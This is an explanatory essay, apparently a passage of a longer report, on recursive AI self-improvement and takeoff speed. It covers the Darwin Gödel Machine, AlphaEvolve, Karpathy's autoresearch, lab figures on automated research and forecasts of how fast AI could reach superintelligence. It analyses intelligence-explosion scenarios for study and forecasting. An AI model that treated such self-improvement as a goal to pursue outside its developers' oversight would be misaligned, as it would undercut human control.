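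Over 80 cycles, the share of tasks the agent solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run, its score on another benchmark, Polyglot, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two cycles running at a time, so each cycle took about eight hours. The 2.5-fold gain on SWE-bench averages little more than 1 per cent per cycle, compounded.

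The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The agent improved the tools and procedures around it, for example by adding ways to replace short passages of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, or to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original software solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the improved software 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share rose only from 23 to 33 per cent.

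The most important result for a takeoff is evidence that the agent became better at improving itself, at least for a while. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so that no improvement helped to produce the next one. Its gains soon tapered off, while the self-improving version kept getting better.

The experiment doesn't show how far the process could go. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains, and the SWE-bench score can't rise 2.5-fold again because that would take it to 125 per cent. The best agent performed about as well as the best verified open-source agent, but not as well as the leading commercial ones. People designed the procedure for choosing which version to develop next, and the agent couldn't change it.

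Later systems address some of these weaknesses. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges each version of an agent by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent can be the ancestor of a very good one. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task and so doesn't need a separate period of self-improvement.

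### Programs that speed up training

Other loops improve the code that trains a model. In Google's AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Work that had taken experts weeks took days of automated experiments. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way of scheduling tasks, which recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

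These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but would do little to speed up a takeoff. A 1 per cent saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, ordinary research produces the same improvement in about three days. The figures also imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent.

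In March 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run experiments on the training of a small language model for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. The agent averaged one experiment about every four minutes, and one in 35 produced a useful change. Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried Karpathy's program, autoresearch, on a model for his company's data and reported a 19 per cent gain after 37 experiments in one night.

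Karpathy keeps a public leaderboard of how long his training program, nanochat, takes to produce a model as good as GPT-2. An early version shows the time falling from 3.04 to 2.76 hours within a week, before the agent's changes. Apidog, a software company, says on its blog that two later entries, both with changes found by autoresearch, cut the time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours. If the first was the 11 per cent improvement that Kahn describes, the second was a smaller gain of about 8 per cent, but two rounds are far too few to establish a trend.

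| Loop | What improved | Attempts | Time per attempt | Total gain | Did gains shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | software around an unchanged model | 80 | about 8 hours, two at a time | from 20 to 50 per cent of tasks solved | not clearly |
| AlphaEvolve | code for training Gemini | no figure | days for the whole search | 1 per cent less training time | no figure |
| Autoresearch (Karpathy) | training of a separate, small model | 700 | about 4 minutes | 11 per cent less training time | perhaps, in a second round |
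| Autoresearch (Lütke) | a company's own model | 37 | one night for all 37 | 19 per cent better performance | no figure |

Only the Darwin Gödel Machine completed the loop many times, with each improved version able to produce the next. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments but completed no cycle of self-improvement, because it changed a different, much weaker model rather than itself. AlphaEvolve is in between, because it can speed up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. This can eventually lead to a better AlphaEvolve, but only through a new Gemini model, and the gain so far has been tiny.

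Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use his method. Groups of agents would adjust small models, then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He admits that this will be harder than his own experiment, in which the agent worked on only 630 lines of code, but regards the remaining work as ordinary engineering. Critics replied that companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

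Unlike company announcements, small public challenges let anyone compare the agents' contributions with what people achieved on the same task. METR (2026) therefore suggests using such challenges to track how much AI speeds up research.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The figures for whole laboratories are larger, but nearly all come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check them. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

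Neither figure measures how much faster Anthropic's research has become. If AI did 26 per cent of the old work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because some of what AI does may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

Measures of output have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in a company survey for the safety document on Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI made them only about four times as productive. In a METR survey of technical workers, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Both surveys rely on people's guesses about their own productivity, and Cunningham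 and colleagues think Anthropic's fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

Anthropic has also tested its models on separate research tasks, including one that involves making training code run faster. According to the blogger desty's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best speed-up on this task rose from threefold to 52-fold within a year, while a skilled person manages about fourfold. The 52-fold gain is far larger than AlphaEvolve's older result of 1 per cent. A likely reason is that a test program contains a lot of waste for a model to remove, while experts have already spent years tuning the code that trains a leading model. The test result therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast.

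Another of Anthropic's tests assesses judgement by comparing a model's choice of the next step in real research sessions with a person's. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The lead is modest, but its growth over five months matters more than its size, because judgement is the ability sceptics most often expect AI to lack.

OpenAI's figures measure how much it uses AI more than what that use has achieved. In July 2026 it announced that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have started below 1 per cent. The company presumably moved so much compute to these models because they were useful, but using more compute doesn't necessarily mean making more progress.

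The same models still fail at some ordinary parts of research. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 can't solve some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers solved in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues find, from the safety documents for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, where each attempt gets a score, but do badly at tracking down complicated faults. If a laboratory automates only the optimisation work, its people will soon spend most of their time tracking down faults.

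### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their answer depends on how much each extra point raises research productivity.

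The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

returns to research × productivity gain per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first factor is r, the returns to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, calculated from the growth in staff and chips. Efficiency has therefore grown as fast as effort, which makes r equal to 1.

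For the third factor, they use the relationship between the index and training compute. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

The remaining factor, the middle one, has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, if efficiency triples in one year, AI gains seven points. To triple efficiency again the next year with the same people and chips, those seven points have to make research three times as productive, which takes roughly 15 per cent per point.

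To estimate the gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which compounds to a factor of about four over 16 points. At that rate, tripling efficiency would make research only about 1.9 times as productive, so the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

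Chan and colleagues accept this conclusion but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The 9 per cent is an average, and later points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight would have to add about 16 per cent each to reach a fourfold gain, which is already around the threshold.

But both numbers could easily be wrong. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows the result of using each estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged.

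| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 42 per cent |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, used in the calculation | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues, all stages of training | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho, all stages of training | 7 per cent |

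If the tenfold estimate is right, the 9 per cent gain is already enough to have started a self-sustaining acceleration. But the estimate doesn't fit well with the index's actual rise. Training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year, and together with a tenfold improvement in algorithms, this would raise the index by 24 or 25 points a year. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. A threefold improvement implies 16 to 18 points, which is much closer.

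The 9 per cent is even less certain. If the true productivity gain is twofold, as in the upper part of METR's survey, the figure falls to about 4 per cent. The calculation also divides survey answers about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, by the index score of another, Claude Opus 4.8. And it treats a gain for engineers as a gain for research as a whole. Research also needs compute for experiments, so an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make the laboratory four times as fast. All these problems except the mismatch between models suggest that the real figure is below 9 per cent.

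Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending, which is a useful check. Older data on the trade-off between training compute and the compute for running a model suggest that one index point is worth the same as having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the benefit to research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. A 15 per cent benefit would then require a share between half and all of the budget, and even the 9 per cent estimate would require roughly 30 to 60 per cent. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

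This again suggests that 9 per cent is too high. But the check assumes that laboratories have already adjusted their budgets to what AI can do, and they are clearly still adjusting when a share of compute grows a hundredfold in half a year.

It may also be wrong to assume that better algorithms are as good as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the amount of training compute limits how good an algorithm can usefully be. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would soon reach that limit, and further discoveries would not help until more chips arrived. Evidence that better algorithms have helped most at large scale gives this idea some support. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected more chips every year. With no new chips, AI might find methods that suit the ones it has.

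The calculation also leaves out money. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. This loop already operates at AI companies. An acceleration could therefore sustain itself even if each index point adds less than 15 per cent, though it would be delayed until the new chips arrived.

### AI that gets better mainly at improving AI

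A loop could also pass the threshold without producing the kind of AI that a takeoff requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop can continue if only the narrow ones improve, so AI's abilities in fields with slow feedback, such as medicine and management, could fall far behind.

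The results so far fit this description fairly well. The 52-fold speed-up, autoresearch and AlphaEvolve all involve problems where a computer can quickly score each attempt. Progress on such problems may also be short-lived, for two reasons.

Training contains several processes, and AI may be able to improve only some of them. Suppose two processes each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. With a thousandfold improvement, the overall gain is still just under 2 times. Progress then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

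The other reason is that some improvements, such as making code run faster on existing chips, can yield only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to bring the largest gains where results take few resources to check, as with the speed of a finished model, and smaller gains where checking takes many, as with a new network design. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows.

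A narrow loop could still lead to broader improvements. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark score might find a method for learning from very few examples, or for continuing to learn while people use it, and either discovery could improve all its abilities. But the number of narrow improvements a laboratory makes doesn't help predict when that might happen.

### Has progress become any faster?

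If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, capabilities should eventually rise faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index did accelerate, but too early for AI's help with research to be the cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd dates the change to early 2024. Popst argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum that this was at least 18 months before coding tools made researchers at the laboratories noticeably faster.

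Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary. Laboratories have been expanding training methods that are expensive to scale up but started from a very low level. Spending on a method can easily grow tenfold when it takes up 1 per cent of the training budget, but not when it takes up half. If this explains the faster trend, progress will slow once these methods use much of the budget, unless AI research makes up the difference.

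Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. He also looks at less direct signs. Revenue from leading AI models seems to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. The price of compute may be rising, which would happen if better algorithms raised the value of each chip faster than factories could make new ones.

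The best reply to the sceptics is that large-scale automation is very recent. At Anthropic, AI completed only 1 per cent of research and development largely by itself in March 2026, and the company reported 26 per cent for August. Laboratories spend months on experiments and training before a release, so a model released that summer was mostly the product of earlier work. The steady trend up to mid-2026 is therefore good evidence that AI was not driving progress in 2024 or 2025, but weak evidence about the effect of automation at the August level.

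By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms normally add about seven index points a year. If AI doubled that pace while compute grew as before, the index would rise by about 21 points a year instead of 14. After six months, the best model would be three or four points above the old trend. That gap is several times the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so it should be visible in the index, but only after the models that benefited from the faster research had come out.

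## How long do researchers and forecasters expect a takeoff to last?

The evidence so far doesn't settle how long a takeoff would last, so forecasters combine it with guesses about things nobody has measured. Their answers range from days to decades, partly because they define the start and end of a takeoff differently.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model of takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by value, to when it could do all of them as well as a human professional.

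He guessed that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take almost six years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold.

A takeoff of less than a year therefore requires a smaller gap. Davidson took a smaller gap seriously because a human brain has only about three times as many connections as a chimpanzee's, and a model three times as large takes about ten times as much computation to train. But AI might learn some tasks long before others, which would make the gap larger.

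Assuming continuous progress, he gave about a 15 per cent chance that a takeoff would last less than one year and a 60 per cent chance that it would last less than five. Overall, he gave a 25 per cent chance of less than one year, 50 per cent of less than three and 80 per cent of less than ten, assuming that AI reached the final level by 2100.

Davidson's first forecast covers a period that ends roughly where a takeoff, as defined here, begins. His best guess for the next stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence, was less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Quoting only the first forecast makes him sound much more cautious than he was.

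The figures also depend on how hard human-level AI is to build. Davidson assumed that training it with the algorithms of 2020 would take about 10³⁶ operations. When he assumed 10³¹ instead, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from 25 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected.

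### How much progress fits into a year?

Davidson and Houlden measure from a later point, the full automation of AI research, and assume that the supply of chips stops growing. They estimate how many years of AI progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2024, could happen within one year, but they don't forecast when superintelligence would arrive.

At the start, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately speeds up, and the research equation then determines whether it keeps accelerating or slows down. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson and Houlden run the model many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation).

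| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Increase in pace from doubling the number of AI researchers | 11 per cent | 23 per cent | 52 per cent |

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests largely on surveys. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would help, and their answers imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When the interviewers asked about each source of the speed-up separately, the answers implied 28 times as fast. A simple economic formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate because less capable AI would already have made many of the easy improvements.

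In 57 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. If the period is four months instead of one year, the figures are 41 and 12 per cent. Davidson and Houlden trust only the first digit of these numbers.

The one-year results depend little on runaway growth. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Making three years of progress in one year with no new chips therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The range for the initial speed-up alone gives about a 60 per cent chance of that. Ten years of progress requires software to improve 20 times as fast, which has about a 17 per cent chance. So a sudden speed-up that then held steady would produce almost the same odds as the full simulation, in which some runs accelerate and others slow down.

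Ten years of progress in four months would require 60 times the old pace, almost twice the largest initial speed-up in the range. The 12 per cent chance of this therefore depends entirely on progress accelerating after full automation.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two other versions of their model. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain AI models barely changed the results. When AI's contribution built up over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, though this version also assumed higher returns and more room for improvement.

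The takeoff length these results imply depends on the distance to superintelligence, which they very roughly put at ten years of progress beyond full automation. If that guess is right, software alone would have about an 18 per cent chance of producing superintelligence within a year.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), explain the timing in *Takeoff Forecast*. They divide the takeoff into stages and estimate how long each would take human researchers with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work.

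| Milestone | Human time to the next milestone | Speed-up from AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5-fold | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25-fold | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250-fold | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000-fold | April 2028 |

The superhuman coder programs as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose this makes programming about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up only fivefold, because experiments still take time and people still have to choose them.

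The human times add up to 118 years, which AI shortens to 13 months. These numbers are very uncertain. The 80 per cent interval for the human time in the last stage runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the whole takeoff runs from about three months to more than 70 years. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

The scenario is slightly faster than the median forecast, with superintelligence arriving after nine months. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. They made few changes because making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting much of the story. The scenario therefore takes its timing only partly from the forecast, but it isn't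 independent support for the forecast either.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, where both men work, replaced the method with a simulation that includes growth in compute. The simulation gives special weight to research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from their results. It measures the takeoff from the arrival of an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire programming staff but needn't be as fast or numerous as the superhuman coder.

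With Lifland's inputs, the simulation gives a 26 per cent chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder and 43 per cent within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his own forecast, partly because the simulation leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and partly because laboratories with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

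The new simulation produces a slower takeoff than the old one mainly because it assumes that research taste improves more slowly. In the old simulation, each doubling of how much AI speeds up research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new one, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before.

Going from a 5-fold to a 2,000-fold speed-up takes almost nine doublings. If the first doubling takes four months, nine take about 13 months at the old ratio and seven years at the new one. Takeoffs in the new simulation are faster than this because growing compute and better programming also speed up progress. The simulation still gives a 38 per cent chance that a takeoff, counted from the superhuman coder, will be at least as fast as the old median.

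Kokotajlo also expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the simulation does. He trusts the simulation less on how long a takeoff will last than on when it will start. He didn't expect much new evidence on takeoff speed during 2026, and he thought disagreements about how to build such a model mattered more than the exact inputs.

The group revised the simulation again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the earlier version ignored the time it takes to train a new model with better algorithms. Including that time made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland's new inputs partly offset this, because he had raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste was improving, based on a forthcoming test.

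A third forecaster in the group imposed a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case research involves delays that the model leaves out. This cuts the probability of a shorter takeoff by a quarter. He also imposed maximum lengths of two, five or ten years in most of the simulations, because AI could speed up chip production. He counts the takeoff as over when AI matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, which comes before superintelligence.

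The August forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically possible. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to check whether AI is safe. So neither set of figures allows for delays like OpenAI's 11-day pause, or for laws that limit the pace.

### What AI researchers say

These forecasts come from a small circle of people who often rely on one another's estimates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) covers a wider range of opinion, drawing on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

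Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what companies would do with such systems and how governments should respond. They also asked whether the participants had read AI 2027 and how it compared with their own expectations.

Most participants expected AI to progress from programming assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Sixteen participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of AI achieving recursive self-improvement.

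Neither group reads the evidence neutrally. Company researchers have seen recent progress from the inside, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Academics told the interviewers that their profession rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage their reputation. The sample is also small and not random. Invitations went to 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations.

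Field and colleagues give no estimate of takeoff length, and their list of questions doesn't include a request for one. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also sets no time limit, so participants could agree with it whether they expected the process to take ten weeks or ten years.

### The shortest and longest estimates

Steven Byrnes still defends the small-team scenario described earlier, in which a takeoff could last only days or weeks. A critic who replied to his essay gave about a 3 per cent chance to an extreme version, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of takeoff shorter than two weeks. The critic expected a takeoff to last six months to a few years, but he gave a 20 per cent chance that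 a sudden advance would bring at least two years' progress at some point before AI was far beyond human level.

At the slower end, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude, according to Davidson and Houlden. Recent progress has raised effective compute about tenfold a year, so a tenfold improvement would equal roughly one year's progress. If superintelligence is ten orders of magnitude beyond full automation, the remaining nine orders of magnitude would take nine years at the recent pace, or longer if the chip supply grew more slowly than before.

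### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | economic model, growing compute | 25 per cent under 1 year, 50 per cent under 3, 80 per cent under 10 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | full automation of AI research | no fixed end | simulation, fixed compute | 57 per cent for 3 years' progress in one, 18 per cent for 10 |
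| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | superhuman coder | superintelligence | estimates of human time and speed-ups, fixed training compute | median about 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | automated coder | superintelligence | simulation with growing compute, adjusted by judgement | 30 per cent under 1 year, 60 per cent under 3 |
| Byrnes, 2025 | unimpressive AI | superintelligence | argument from the human brain | days, weeks or perhaps months |
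| Erdil and Barnett, 2025 | automated AI research | software explosion ends | sceptical argument | at most about one order of magnitude |

A forecast of takeoff length can change considerably with the chosen starting point, even when the forecaster's view of AI stays the same. In 2023, Davidson's estimate of the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year fell from 25 to 10 per cent when he measured from the automation of 20 per cent of AI research to the point where AI could do all of it. He expected AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so this measure starts while progress is still slower.

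Compute mainly affects the slow cases. If the supply of chips is fixed and software improvements become too hard to find, progress can almost stop, which helps explain why the interval in *Takeoff Forecast* extends beyond 70 years. In the AI Futures Project's newer simulation, additional chips keep AI improving even when software progress slows, so very long takeoffs are less likely.

None of these forecasts includes a number of learning cycles, but Davidson and Houlden's figures allow a rough calculation. They assume that software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months, with each doubling helping research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. If laboratories could improve their AI only through three-month training runs, a year would allow four cycles, and each would need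 a 64-fold gain. With one-month runs, a year would allow twelve cycles, and each would need a fourfold gain.

This count is only approximate because the paper's conversions are inconsistent. By the same reasoning, ten years of progress would take 80 doublings. But a footnote gives only four doublings for each year of overall progress, which would put even the most distant limit 64 doublings away. The simulation presumably used a different conversion, since it sometimes reaches ten years of progress.

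The AI 2027 forecast leaves even less time for long training runs. Its three stages last four or five months each, so if every milestone required a new model trained from scratch, each run and the research before it would have to fit into that time. Three consecutive runs of the length that Epoch AI's trend implies for the end of 2026 would take about two years. A 13-month takeoff would therefore require much shorter runs, or reaching some milestones through post-training.
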